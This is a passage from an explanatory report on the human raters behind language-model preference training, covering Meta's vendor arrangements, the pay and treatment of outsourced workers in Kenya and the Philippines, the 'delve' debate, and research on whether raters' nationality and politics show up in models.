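Meta let others download the model but did not publish its preference labels. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a few raters supplied most of the 1.4 million comparisons, as a few did at OpenAI and Anthropic.

Touvron and colleagues also don't identify the vendors, referring only to "annotation platforms and vendors" in their account of the data. Yet they found that the choice of vendor could markedly affect the resulting model's performance. They don't explain whether the vendors differed in the people they recruited, the training they gave them or how carefully they checked their work.

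A vendor's list of customers would be weak evidence of who supplied Llama 2's raters, since Lambert reports that some vendors have advertised customers they never worked for. Meta's 2025 investment in Scale AI doesn't establish who supplied them in 2023 either.

### How developers buy preference labels

Lambert describes these contracts from the buyer's side. A developer first has to find a vendor with available raters. Vendors tend to favor customers with big budgets and famous names, so a newcomer may have to wait, though vendors often discount the first batches. Some vendors have delivered what they promised only after the customer threatened legal or financial action.

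The first weeks of a typical six-week contract are for calibration. The developer checks the labels, tells the vendor what the raters have misunderstood, and usually has to discard more of the early data than the later data. By the fourth or fifth week, the labels should be visibly improving the model.

The timetable is hard to change because the vendor has already scheduled its raters. The developer can't just store the labels for later, since they are most useful for the model whose answers the raters compared. A team that isn't ready may have to keep paying for judgments on answers from a model it has little confidence in. Lambert thinks developers probably spend millions of dollars on labels that never go into a final model.

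Meta collected comparisons for Llama 2 for more than twice as long as that typical contract lasted. It set aside 1,000 comparisons from each batch to test its reward models, so it could track weekly how well they predicted raters' choices.

A vendor can also check its raters directly. *Inside the data factory*, a post by the vendor Labelbox, describes measuring how often raters agree with one another and how often they match benchmark answers. Labelbox generally considers agreement above 75–80% good, depending on the task. InstructGPT's training raters agreed about 73% of the time, just below that range. Comparisons often have no correct answer to check against at the start, so a vendor may rely more on agreement, which Bai and colleagues had found a poor guide to quality.

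Some monitoring is probably still necessary. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025), which proposes ways to assess and pay raters, assumes that raters mean well but will drift into random, effortless choices if nobody checks their work.

Lambert doesn't say whether the vendor tells the developer who the raters are. Chalkidis quotes Anthropic's documentation for Claude 3, a later model, in which data platforms are "responsible for engaging and managing data workers". Under such an arrangement, the vendor would normally hold the raters' names and pay records, and the developer might receive only the labels. Meta's staff marked the written parts of the selection tests themselves, so they could presumably tell applicants apart, but they didn't need to know where any applicant lived to do this.

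The price of Llama 2's labels is also uncertain. Lambert's blog post *Llama 2*, published on Interconnects when the model came out, puts it at about $25 million in the summary and over $8 million further down. In a note at the top, he says he first overestimated the cost by a factor of two, and he seems to have corrected only one of the figures. They work out to about $18 and $6 per comparison. Both are outside estimates of what Meta paid vendors at market rates, not of what the raters received.

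### Llama 3, Llama 4 and Muse

Meta collected new preference labels for Llama 3 in six rounds. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes the process as similar to Llama 2's, with an extra step in which raters could improve the answer they had chosen, either by rewriting it or by telling the model what to change. Some prompts therefore had three ranked answers, with the edited one at the top. A rater who rewrote an answer could add her own phrasing to the training data as well as her preferences.

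Meta also reviewed the Llama 3 labels and gave the raters feedback. According to Chalkidis, Meta dropped comparisons between similar answers before training the reward model. This would have removed many of the close comparisons that had become common in Llama 2's later batches. He found no information on how Meta hired or selected Llama 3's raters.

Meta documented Llama 4, released in April 2025, even less. Chalkidis quotes one sentence from its model card, a short document summarizing the model, which describes combining "human-generated data from our vendors" with synthetic data to reduce safety risks. The sentence confirms that Meta still bought human work from more than one vendor, but it doesn't specify whether that work included preference labels. Chalkidis last updated his audit in September 2025, so it does not cover Muse, the family of models that succeeded Llama in 2026.

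Lambert notes that vendors' standard contracts often prohibit developers from publishing their labels. By his account, as of 2026 nobody had released an open model together with all its human preference data and the methods used to collect it.

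## Raters in Kenya, the Philippines and other low-wage countries

Developers rarely publish where their raters live, so most of what outsiders know about this work in poorer countries comes from journalists who interviewed workers. Their reports describe much less preference rating than other data labeling. A worker in Nairobi might draw boxes around cars in a video, sort violent passages into categories or choose between two chatbot answers, and only the last of these produces preference labels.

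General statements about the workforce tend to group different rating jobs together. *Hidden humans make artificial intelligence*, Privacy International's summary of a 2023 Atlantic article, places most people who rate search engines and chatbots in the global South (the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America) and thousands more in the United States. Developers have not published figures to confirm this, and the group probably includes people who only rate search results.

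### Sama's Kenyan workers

The best-known case is OpenAI's work with Sama, a San Francisco company that employs people in Kenya, Uganda and India to label data. *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023), a TIME investigation, is based on payslips, internal documents and interviews with four workers on the project. Starting in November 2021, OpenAI sent Sama tens of thousands of passages of text, some graphically describing child abuse, torture and suicide. About three dozen Kenyans labeled the text in three teams, one each for sexual abuse, hate speech and violence.

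OpenAI used the labels to train a detector that catches such text before it reaches users, and later built the detector into ChatGPT. It also said the work helped remove toxic text from training data. Much of what the workers read seems to have come from the internet, and they were not choosing between a chatbot's answers. Their labels helped determine what ChatGPT blocks, but probably didn't influence its tone or which side it takes in an argument, since nothing in Perrigo's account suggests that the labels were used to train a reward model.

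OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour. According to Perrigo, the workers took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour. The minimum wage for a receptionist in Nairobi was $1.52 at the time. Sama put the range at $1.46 to $3.74 and said that the $12.50 also had to cover infrastructure, benefits and the salaries of team leaders. Three workers said Sama expected them to label 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, which leaves two to four minutes for each. Sama said the number was 70, or nearly eight minutes each.

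All four of the workers Perrigo interviewed said the job had scarred them mentally. Sama canceled the work in February 2022, eight months early.

### Remotasks

Scale AI supplied raters for several of OpenAI's early projects, including InstructGPT, and recruits many of its workers through a website called Remotasks. *AI Is a Lot of Work* (Dzieza, 2023), an investigation for The Verge and New York Magazine, found that neither company's website mentioned the other and that most of the workers Dzieza spoke with did not know the two were connected. Projects had code names such as "Crab Generation" and "Pillbox Bratwurst", so workers often did not know who a task was for or what its purpose was.

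In Nairobi, a man Dzieza calls Joe trained 50 Remotasks recruits every two weeks. They learned to categorize clothes in selfies, identify rooms from a robot vacuum's camera and outline motorcycles in laser scans. Joe had earned $1.20 an hour labeling for another vendor, CloudFactory. Kenyan workers said Remotasks paid about $5 to $10 an hour when it first arrived, but by early 2023 their pay had fallen to between $1 and $3. Remotasks workers in the United States generally earned $10 to $25 an hour.

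Victor, a Kenyan worker, had followed instructions nearly identical to OpenAI's, so Dzieza concluded that he had likely been training ChatGPT, for about $3 an hour. Dzieza does not say whether Victor compared answers or did some other task. Another Kenyan was rating a chatbot's responses on seven criteria, but he had ChatGPT do it for him. He could finish a $10 task in minutes and said he got high marks for quality.

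That man ran several accounts in several countries. Other workers rented proxy servers and bought fake IDs to appear to be in Singapore, the Netherlands or Mississippi, wherever there was work. Victor doubled his pay by appearing to work from Malaysia. Scale suspended accounts that it caught doing this, but it probably did not catch them all. A developer that paid for raters in the United States may therefore have received some labels from Nairobi, and a table of raters' countries based on account records could undercount Kenyans.

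Tan and Cabato (2023) interviewed 36 current and former Remotasks freelancers in the Philippines for *Behind the AI boom, an army of workers in 'digital sweatshops'*, a Washington Post investigation. Former employees told them that at least 10,000 Filipinos worked on the site. The tasks included telling pedestrians from palm trees, labeling images of politicians and celebrities, and editing text for language models like ChatGPT. Editing text is closer to writing demonstrations than to choosing between answers.

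Remotasks workers in the Philippines initially earned up to $200 a week. Rates fell sharply in 2021, around the time Remotasks expanded to India and Venezuela, and a former employee of its Philippine affiliate said that pay for some tasks dropped from $10 to less than a cent. Of the 36 freelancers, 34 said that Remotasks had delayed, reduced or canceled payments for finished work. One expected $50 for three days' work and got $12. Scale told the reporters that delays or interruptions were "exceedingly rare", but internal messages they saw contained frequent notices of late or missing payments.

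| Workforce | Client | Task | Pay | Preference rating? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sama, Kenya, 2021–22 | OpenAI | Labeling violent, sexual and hateful text | $1.32–$2 an hour according to Perrigo; $1.46–$3.74 according to Sama | No, the labels trained a filter |
| CloudFactory, Kenya, before Joe joined Remotasks in 2019 | Not named | Labeling video for self-driving cars | $1.20 an hour | No |
| Remotasks, Kenya, to 2023 | Usually hidden from workers; probably OpenAI in one case | Mostly labeling images and video | $5–$10 an hour at first, later $1–$3 | In at least one case, by a man with accounts in several countries |
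| Remotasks, Philippines, to 2023 | Usually not identified; Scale's customers included OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft | Labeling images and video, editing text | Up to $200 a week at first, later often below the minimum wage of $6–$10 a day | Not described |

### Later reports and other countries

Academic research on African digital labor began before chatbots were trained on human preferences. Social Europe published an article drawn from a study for which researchers interviewed people in South Africa, Ghana, Nigeria, Uganda and Kenya between 2014 and 2019. The study shows that African workers were already helping to build AI and related technologies, but it ended before OpenAI hired the InstructGPT raters.

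Later reporting describes similar pay. Muldoon, Graham and Cant (2024), in *Meet Mercy and Anita*, put the earnings of African content moderators and data workers at just over a dollar an hour. Casilli (2025), in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)*, quotes a September 2025 newspaper report, according to which people who check and correct chatbots' output earn more than data annotators in Nairobi or Bogotá, who mostly label data for AI models or self-driving cars. If that is right, the lowest-paid workers in these stories are often not the people who supply preference labels.

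Some of the work is even further from rating. 404 Media's *'AI Is African Intelligence'* describes Michael Geoffrey Asia, a Kenyan who spent eight hours a day labeling pornographic videos frame by frame for an AI data company. He then started a second job, sending people sexual messages under various personas for a service that sold AI companions.

In South Africa, the advertised jobs sound more like rating. Pulitzer Center's *Fuelling the AGI Hype* (2025) found hundreds, sometimes thousands, of LinkedIn advertisements for "AI tutors" and similar roles. But it describes this recruitment as a way for companies to win contracts with big technology firms, so the number of advertisements may be a poor measure of how many people rate answers.

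In *How Big Tech hides its outsourced African workforce*, Wangari and Vaidyanathan report on a map of outsourced digital workers in 39 African countries and say that some of the intermediaries did not sufficiently comply with legal requests for worker data.

### American guidelines and foreign raters

A rater in Manila may use guidelines from San Francisco to judge a chatbot answer written for a user in Chicago. Filipino workers on Remotasks said each project went through several levels of review before teams in the United States evaluated it. If reviewers rejected the work, the worker might have to redo it, receive as little as 2% of the fee or get nothing. This gives raters a strong reason to judge by what they think the Americans want rather than by their own taste.

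Guidelines can also be very literal. Dzieza signed up for Remotasks himself and took a course on labeling clothes in photos. The instructions read "DO LABEL items that are real and can be worn by humans". The test showed him a magazine with pictures of women in dresses. He decided the dresses were not real clothes, since nobody can wear a photograph, but that was the wrong answer. Clothes reflected in a mirror also counted as real. The full instructions ran to 43 printed pages and told workers to label leggings but not tights, and costumes but not armor.

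The engineers cared more about consistency than about whether a rule sounded sensible, because an image model learns badly if people label some reflected shirts and skip others. A worker told Dzieza that the job meant learning to think like a robot.

Guidelines for chatbots leave more room for judgment. InstructGPT's guidelines warned against some American assumptions, such as taking "football" to mean the American game, though the Filipino and Bangladeshi raters may have been less prone to these than the researchers were. On other subjects, the guidelines could conflict with a rater's own view. Suppose a rater in Dhaka believes that a family should settle a young person's career together. When the would-be baker asks how to tell her parents she is leaving medical school, this rater would prefer answer B, which suggests talking to them before deciding. But the guidelines define a helpful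 answer as one that follows the user's intention, and the user has asked how to break the news. A rater who follows the guidelines would therefore choose A, whether she is in Dhaka or Ohio.

If the user had instead asked whether to leave medical school, the guidelines would not give an answer, and the rater would have to rely on her own view. Her background would therefore matter most on questions the guidelines don't cover, and there are many of those because users can ask anything.

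Raters may also misread the text they judge. Google once sent Reddit posts to workers in India, who labeled the emotion in each. Surge AI employees who knew American internet culture later relabeled the posts and judged 30% of the original labels wrong. The Indian workers had labeled "Yay, cold McDonald's. My favorite" as love. Surge sells labeling, so it benefits from finding fault with other people's labels. Google had also removed the context from each post, which would have made sarcasm hard for anyone to spot. Still, a rater who misses a joke in a prompt can't easily tell which answer responds to it better.

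### Did African raters teach ChatGPT to "delve"?

In 2024 the investor Paul Graham wrote on X that he had noticed the word "delve", which many people took as a sign of ChatGPT, in a business pitch he had received. Nigerians objected, and one reply collected by TheCable, a Nigerian news site, called the word "normal regular parlance in Nigeria". Soon afterwards, Alex Hern suggested in The Guardian that ChatGPT's use of the word might be connected to its use in Nigeria. Willison (2024) sets out the argument in *How cheap, outsourced labour in Africa is shaping AI English*, a blog post that takes its title from Hern's column. Companies like OpenAI outsource data work to countries such as Nigeria, where wages are low and English is excellent. Raters there vote for the answers they like best, so the models may have learned to write formal Nigerian English. Willison called this "a pretty solid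 theory".

For this to be true, Nigerians, or other Africans whose English is similar, must have supplied many of ChatGPT's labels. They must also have liked "delve" more than other raters would have, and training must have passed that preference on to the model.

There is little evidence that ChatGPT had many African raters. OpenAI's InstructGPT survey recorded only one, a Zimbabwean, but it covered less than half of the raters, and there is no documentation of who ChatGPT's later raters were. Sama's Kenyan workers read descriptions of violence to help build a filter, rather than rating the model's responses. Victor was probably a ChatGPT rater.

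The second claim is that "delve" is more common in the raters' English. Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, identified 21 words that had surged in medical abstracts since 2020 and that ChatGPT-3.5 used much more than human authors did. "Delves" appeared 183 times per million words in ChatGPT's abstracts and 0.3 times per million in human-written ones. Juzek and Ward then looked up the 21 words in the International Corpus of English, which has samples of English from many countries, and found no evidence that the words were especially common in any variety.

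This result counts against the idea that ChatGPT simply writes as Nigerians do. If Nigerians used "delves" as often as ChatGPT did, a million words of their English would contain it well over a hundred times. But most of the samples have only about a million words each, too few to detect a modest difference. In another corpus, made up mostly of news, "delve" occurs about twice per million words. If Nigerians used it twice as often, we would expect four occurrences in the sample instead of two, a difference that could easily arise by chance. The Nigerians who answered Graham were also defending formal writing, which a general corpus may not contain much of.

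*Why Does A.I. Write Like … That?* (2025) quotes an article describing a rival explanation, that models pick up regional usages from training on nearly the whole internet rather than from raters. Juzek and Ward's counts are hard to reconcile with this explanation, because the 21 words were generally far rarer in news, Wikipedia and scientific abstracts than in ChatGPT's writing. However, OpenAI has not published what ChatGPT was trained on.

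There is better evidence that late-stage training is involved. Juzek and Ward measured how predictable different texts were to Llama 2 before and after its fine-tuning and RLHF. Before this training, abstracts by ChatGPT and by people were about equally predictable. Afterwards both were more predictable, but ChatGPT's much more so, so the training had moved Llama 2 towards ChatGPT's style. The comparison can't separate the effect of raters' choices from that of the answers people wrote for the model to imitate, and a writer who liked "delve" could have used it in those answers.

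Juzek and Ward also ran an experiment in which 201 people in India chose between pairs of abstracts, one with several of the 21 words and one without. The participants showed no significant preference overall, but when an abstract had "delve" in its first sentence, they preferred the version without it. By 2024 some of them may have associated the word with ChatGPT, which the original model's raters could not have done. Juzek and Ward called the experiment inconclusive, partly because forcing ChatGPT to use particular words had made some abstracts worse.

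For a second experiment in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) recruited 400 people from poorer countries where English is widely used, 90% of them in Africa and 10% in Southeast Asia. The researchers generated many versions of each abstract with a newer Llama model, then paired versions of similar length in which one had more words typical of the fine-tuned model than the other. They discarded the answers of 187 people, mostly for failing attention checks. The rest preferred the version with more of these words 52.4% of the time, a small difference but unlikely to be due to chance.

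A preference this slight can still have a large effect. If a pool's labels split 52.4 to 47.6 in favor of one wording, the reward model should learn a gap of log(0.524/0.476), or about 0.096. With the penalty OpenAI used for InstructGPT (β = 0.02), the odds of the favored wording would have to grow by a factor of e^(0.096/0.02), or about 120, before the penalty canceled out its advantage. Real training would probably stop well short of that, and a reward model might not pick up so small a difference at all. But the calculation shows how raters could make a word common without any of them feeling strongly about it.

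The 2025 experiment supports the idea that raters contribute to the overuse of certain words, but it gives much less support to Hern's theory. Before choosing the pairs, Juzek and Ward removed every version containing any of the original 21 words, so no rater judged a version containing "delve". They also had no comparison group, such as American raters, who might have preferred the same versions just as often. They cite Perrigo's report on Sama among their evidence that companies recruit raters in the global South, although Sama's workers did a different job.

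Juzek and Ward leave open whether dialect, age or the task itself explains the preference for the overused words. Age could matter because raters tend to be young, and almost all of these words were already spreading before ChatGPT. As for the task, hurried raters might treat an impressive word as a sign of a good answer, because looking for one is quicker than checking the content. This could happen in any country, though low pay per task would encourage it.

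The overused words also changed between models. In Juzek and Ward's tests, GPT-4o-mini used "delves" about an eighth as often as ChatGPT-3.5, but "underscores" 17 times as often. If a Nigerian dialect were the main cause, the same words would probably persist for as long as the raters did. But OpenAI may have changed its raters, or acted to reduce the use of "delve" after it became a joke. Human feedback probably contributes to the overuse of some words, but the African origin of "delve" is still a guess.

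### Exploitation and wanted income

Critics see the industry as exploitative. Tech Policy Press' *How AI Hype Masks the Exploitation of African Workers*, by journalists who spent a year investigating online piecework in Africa, asks whether this work is a new form of colonial extraction. Cheryll Soriano, a professor in Manila who studies digital labor, told Tan and Cabato that platforms like Remotasks avoid minimum wages and fair contracts by hiring people as freelancers and setting their own terms. In 2023 the Oxford Internet Institute gave Remotasks 1 out of 10 for its labor standards. Scale said it was disappointed by the score and proud of the opportunities it provided.

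Many of the workers still wanted the income. One worker recalled that when Sama's managers said they were ending the OpenAI contracts to spare staff from such material, the staff replied that they needed the job to support their families. Most then moved to work without the $70 monthly bonus for explicit content, and some lost their jobs. Some Kenyans took risks to do more of this work by buying fake IDs to get onto Remotasks projects. In Nigeria, the technology news site Techsoma complains that African workers face restricted access, sudden terminations and lower pay than people in Western countries.

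Both views can be true, because people can need a job and still be cheated in it. How well the work paid also depended on when they did it. A Filipino who made $200 a week in the early years of Remotasks earned more than three times the highest regional minimum wage, assuming a six-day week. After the rates fell, workers often earned less than the minimum for the same kind of task. Philip Alchie Elemento, a former worker on the site, said that Scale could exploit Filipinos "because they know we don't have a choice".

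Some workers have organized to improve their jobs. TIME reported that Richard Mathenge, who labeled text for OpenAI at Sama, was among 150 African AI workers who voted to organize. Kenya now also has a Data Labelers Association.

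## Whether raters' nationality, education and politics show up in the models

Raters who pass on a taste for certain words might also pass on their opinions. Chatbots' answers to political questions match the views of some groups of people better than others. A common explanation is that the models learned these views from their raters, but they could also have acquired them in at least two other ways.

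A model's leanings may also come from its pretraining text, the writing from which it first learns to predict the next word, or from the guidelines raters must follow in deciding what to reward, regardless of their own views.

Suppose a chatbot always tells people who want to become bakers that the decision is theirs. This could come from its pretraining text, if that includes many advice columns by people who think adults should decide such things for themselves. It could come from the raters' guidelines, if they define a helpful answer as one that follows the user's intention. Or it could come from the raters themselves, if they believe in independence and would have chosen that answer without any guidelines. The reply looks the same in all three cases, so a researcher has to change one factor and hold the others fixed to tell them apart. This is difficult for outsiders because developers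 rarely release their guidelines or labels.

### American survey questions

Most claims about raters' politics come from *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* by Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023). They put 1,498 multiple-choice questions to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. The questions came from 15 polls by Pew Research, an American polling organization, on subjects such as guns, privacy and religion. The researchers compared the models' answers with those of 60 groups of Americans, such as Democrats, widowed people and those earning under $30,000.

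The researchers recorded the probability each model gave to each answer option, instead of having it write an answer, and compared these probabilities with how a group of people had answered. Their score is 1 when the two distributions match and 0 when they are as far apart as possible, with partial credit when a model favors options close to the group's. Suppose a question has four options running from "a great deal" to "not at all", and a group splits evenly between the top two. If a model puts all its probability on "a great deal", half of that probability would have to move one step to match the group, a distance of 0.5 steps. The largest possible distance is three steps, so the score is 1 − 0.5/3, or 0.83.

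The table gives average scores for some of the models. The last column is calculated from the published scores.

| Model | Tuned on human feedback? | Conservatives | Moderates | Liberals | Liberal score minus conservative score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI ada | No | 0.810 | 0.822 | 0.798 | −0.012 |
| OpenAI text-ada-001 | Yes | 0.707 | 0.706 | 0.696 | −0.011 |
| OpenAI davinci | No | 0.773 | 0.792 | 0.774 | +0.001 |
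| OpenAI text-davinci-001 | Yes | 0.707 | 0.716 | 0.715 | +0.008 |
| OpenAI text-davinci-002 | Yes | 0.748 | 0.763 | 0.767 | +0.019 |
| OpenAI text-davinci-003 | Yes | 0.683 | 0.705 | 0.721 | +0.038 |
| AI21 j1-grande | No | 0.800 | 0.810 | 0.786 | −0.014 |
| AI21 j1-grande-v2-beta | Yes | 0.780 | 0.804 | 0.788 | +0.008 |

Base models, trained without human feedback, came closest to moderates, people on low incomes, and Protestants or Catholics. OpenAI's tuned models came closer to people who were liberal, well educated, well paid and not religious. From the base model davinci to the tuned text-davinci-003, the score fell by 0.109 for people earning under $30,000 but by only 0.069 for those earning $100,000 or more.

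The answers of these tuned models mostly moved further from those of every group, and the shift away from conservatives was larger than the shift away from liberals. If every question had four options, text-davinci-003 would be 0.95 of a step (the distance between neighbouring options) from the average conservative distribution and 0.84 from the liberal one. Each of the 60 groups was closer to the American public as a whole than any of the nine models was.

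The shift also varied between models. Santurkar and colleagues say AI21's tuned model behaved much like the base models. It stayed closest to moderates but also moved slightly towards liberals. OpenAI's small text-ada-001 remained a little closer to conservatives. Nobody outside the companies knows whether these models had different raters.

Part of the gap arises because text-davinci-003 typically gave one option a probability above 99%, including approval of Joe Biden, whereas even Democrats were divided on most questions. Its answers resembled the most common view among liberals and moderates but did not reflect the minority who disagreed.

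Raters could have produced this without being close to unanimous. If 60% of labels favored one answer, the model's odds of giving it would have to grow more than 600-million-fold before the penalty OpenAI used for InstructGPT canceled out the answer's advantage. Training would stop long before then, but the model could still end up giving that answer almost every time.

### Did the shift match the raters?

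Santurkar and colleagues noted that the groups closest to OpenAI's tuned models "line up" with the raters in the InstructGPT survey, who were mostly young, Southeast Asian or white, and had degrees. They added that the survey included almost nobody aged 65 or over, a group whose opinions the models reflected poorly. In a footnote, they warned that they could not claim to have recovered OpenAI's rater pool, because the raters and data behind its commercial models were not public.

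Later authors tend to omit the footnote. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) explains that a skewed group of annotators can bias a model, then cites the shift toward the views of liberal, wealthy and educated people as though Santurkar and colleagues had shown that skewed annotators caused it.

The match is weaker than it sounds. OpenAI's survey did not ask about politics, income or religion, so of the traits that distinguished the tuned models, only education can be checked against it. Few of the survey's respondents were American, while all 60 groups in the polls were made up of people in the United States, and a Bangladeshi graduate may not share an American graduate's views on gun control.

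The shortage of older raters doesn't explain much either. All nine models, including the base models trained without raters, poorly represented people aged 65 and over, widowed people and frequent churchgoers. The likelier reason is that these groups write less of the text on the internet, although a shortage of older raters may have made the problem worse.

This study can't separate the effect of guidelines from that of raters' opinions, because both affect a model at the same stage. It also doesn't cleanly separate pretraining from human feedback. The researchers classified the models from the companies' incomplete public descriptions and did not have a full set of matched versions from before and after tuning. They also left open whether the opinions a model gives in multiple-choice answers would appear in ordinary conversation.

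### Models tuned without human preference labels

Ryan, Held and Yang (2024) looked at nationality in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*. They compared two base models, Llama 2 and Mistral, with four chatbots built on them. For three of the chatbots, they also had the intermediate version, which had been trained to imitate written answers but not yet trained on preference labels.

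One study used 245 questions from international surveys that people in the United States, China, Jordan, Brazil, Nigeria, Germany and Australia had all answered. It measured how closely each model agreed with each country's answers, then compared that with how closely the model agreed with the American answers.

| Country compared with the US | US lead in agreement, Llama 2 base | US lead in agreement, Llama 2 Chat |
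|---|---|---|
| Jordan | 0.3 points | 4.5 points |
| China | 1.4 points | 3.1 points |
| Nigeria | −2.5 points | 3.5 points |

Llama 2 agreed more with Nigerians than with Americans before tuning, but more with Americans afterwards. Its agreement with Germans and Australians did not change significantly relative to its agreement with Americans.

The other three chatbots, Tülu 2, Starling and Zephyr, moved in much the same way as Llama 2, although their preference labels came from OpenAI's GPT-4 rather than from human raters. This makes the Llama 2 result weaker evidence that Meta's raters were American or had learned to judge like Americans. People had helped to train GPT-4, so some of their opinions may have reached the three chatbots through its labels, mixed with whatever GPT-4 had absorbed from its pretraining and OpenAI's guidelines.

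Ryan and colleagues had Starling's reward model score 181 countries as answers to 554 questions from Reddit, such as which country has the best flag. It rated the United States above 99.4% of the others. Among the countries in a 2017 Gallup poll, its ranking had a correlation of 0.93 with that of American adults, where 1 would be a perfect match. The model's very American preferences came from GPT-4's labels and its own pretraining.

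Yet the chatbot trained with this reward model did not pick up its ranking of countries. The chatbot's ranking stayed close to that of Mistral, the base model. Ryan and colleagues suggest that preference training has little effect on subjects that seldom come up in its prompts. If so, raters' political views would influence a chatbot only to the extent that raters judge political answers. Few of InstructGPT's prompts asked for opinions or moral judgments.

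In a test of English dialects, the choice of example answers apparently did more to widen the gap between dialects than the preference labels did. The models read conversations from a guessing game and had to work out the secret word. Before tuning, they were about equally accurate for American, Indian and Nigerian speakers. Learning to imitate written answers improved Mistral's accuracy by 29 points on American conversations, 20 on Nigerian and 15 on Indian. Preference training, which came next, changed accuracy much less. Overall, the gap between dialects grew from about one point to as much as 17.

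### A left-leaning reward model with no preference labels

For *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 Turbo write 13,855 pairs of political statements, each with a left-leaning and a right-leaning statement on the same topic. Three public reward models, trained on standard preference datasets, all scored the left-leaning statements higher on average. Adding up the coefficients in the paper's regression, which covers 15 topics, puts the right-leaning side ahead only on taxation. The left-leaning side did especially well on climate change and animal rights.

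The left-leaning bias in the results so far could have come from the raters. The researchers then trained 12 more reward models without any preference labels, one for each combination of three base model sizes and four sets of facts and falsehoods, which included science questions and statements based on Wikipedia. These reward models learned only to score a true statement above a false one. Eleven of the 12 still favored the left-leaning statements on average.

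Fulay and colleagues tested two possible explanations for the lean. The first was that some of the facts were political. Keyword searches found political content in about 2% of one dataset and under 1% of the others, and the lean remained after they removed it. The second was that false statements and right-leaning ones shared wording patterns, such as more negatives. A much simpler model that could learn only from short runs of words reproduced the lean on one of the four datasets but not clearly on the others. The researchers did not reach a conclusion about the cause.

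One plausible explanation is that the base models already associated certain political positions with scientific language, for example, and that learning to reward facts strengthened the association. GPT-3.5, which wrote the pairs, may also have written more accurate or more polished statements for the left. Fulay and colleagues warn that the model may have introduced biases of its own. The lean also varied by topic, and by the same calculation the truth-trained models slightly favored the right on five of the 15, most clearly the death penalty.

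A developer that tells raters to put truth first may move its model to the left, even if its guidelines don't mention politics, half of the raters are conservative, and all of them follow the guidelines honestly.

### The same labels on different base models

Other researchers have reached quite different conclusions about whom reward models resemble. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, scored seven public reward models on 493 of the Pew questions that Santurkar and colleagues had collected. The models came closest to the opinions of people from the American South with less formal education, nearly the opposite of the result for OpenAI's tuned chatbots. The ranking of groups was fairly consistent across all seven models.

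Elle tested two of the same reward models as Fulay and colleagues, UltraRM and one from the volunteer project OpenAssistant, so the same models can look liberal in Fulay and colleagues' study and Southern in Elle's. Fulay and colleagues asked which of two political statements got the higher score, whereas Elle converted the scores for every answer option into a distribution and compared it with how a group had split. A reward model that scores all the options about equally will produce a flat distribution, which will be closest to whichever group is most divided. That could account for some of the Southern result. How a model's politics appear depends a good deal on the test, and neither study can show whether the raters were responsible.

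Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, isolated the effect of the base model by holding the labels fixed. An earlier study had compared how two reward models from the same developer, trained on the same preference data, scored answers to the question of what the greatest thing ever is. The one built on Google's Gemma gave its top scores to versions of "Love", and the one built on Meta's Llama to versions of "Freedom".

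Christian and colleagues compared ten leading reward models and found that those built on Llama tended to favor words about individual achievement, such as "success", while those built on Gemma tended to favor words about relationships, such as "friends". The base models showed the same difference before any preference training. When the researchers trained their own reward models on identical labels, the gap narrowed at first but stopped closing about a third of the way through a run on 77,000 comparisons.

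Closing most of the gap between Llama and Gemma took about 100,000 labeled comparisons, though a third family, Qwen, still differed from both then. Meta collected about 14 times as many for Llama 2, so large developers may have enough labels to override much of pretraining's influence. But in a different type of reward model, which keeps more of the base model's ability to write, a large gap remained after more than 630,000 comparisons.

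The experiment by Christian and colleagues shows that two companies could give the same raters the same guidelines and end up with reward models that differ in their values. It covered values such as achievement and friendship but did not test political opinions.

### Changing only the raters

To isolate the effect of raters' own opinions, researchers need to change the raters and keep everything else the same. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) came closest to this in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany through the research site Prolific, aiming for a balance of gender, age, ethnicity and political views. Each person rated five answers to prompts about gender on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness. Everyone worked from the same definitions and the same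 set of prompts and answers.

Conservatives rated the answers as more emotionally aware and more sensitive than liberals did, but political views made no significant difference to ratings of toxicity or helpfulness. Men rated the answers as less toxic than women did.

Ali and colleagues then trained separate versions of seven models on equal numbers of ratings from liberals and conservatives, from White and Black participants, and from women and men. GPT-4o-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, scored the results.

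| Raters compared | Quality measured | Difference between the resulting models |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal and conservative | Emotional awareness | Liberal-trained models 4.9 points higher |
| White and Black | Emotional awareness | White-trained models 4.6 points higher |
| Female and male | Toxicity | Female-trained models 3.5 points lower |

(The points are hundredths of the scoring scale.)

Conservatives gave higher marks for emotional awareness, but the models trained on their ratings showed less of it. Perhaps ratings from people who are already satisfied with most answers change a model less.

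The effects were consistent, so raters' backgrounds can show up in a model. The effects were also narrow. For example, training on liberals' ratings of emotional awareness had no significant effect on toxicity. Some technical choices mattered more than who the raters were. Training on every individual rating cut toxicity by 24.2 points, while training on the majority's view cut it by 15.8. That 8.4-point gap is more than twice the difference between women's and men's ratings.

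Members of the same group also disagreed with one another a great deal. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, liberals scored 0.39 on toxicity and conservatives 0.33. A rater's politics is therefore a weak predictor of how she will judge a particular answer. *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (2025) compared the labels of three language models with those of human annotators on four tasks, and similarly found that the amount of disagreement among the annotators predicted a model's agreement with them better than their demographics did.

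Ali and colleagues' pool differed from a commercial one, so the differences between groups could be larger or smaller in commercial models. Nobody had screened the participants for agreement with a developer's researchers, which would probably have reduced those differences. But each person rated only five answers, while a company's raters may supply thousands of labels over several rounds. The experiment shows that liberal and conservative raters can produce models with a different manner towards users. It did not measure the models' political opinions, so it is not evidence that these raters would produce models with different views on tax.

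### What is known about raters' politics

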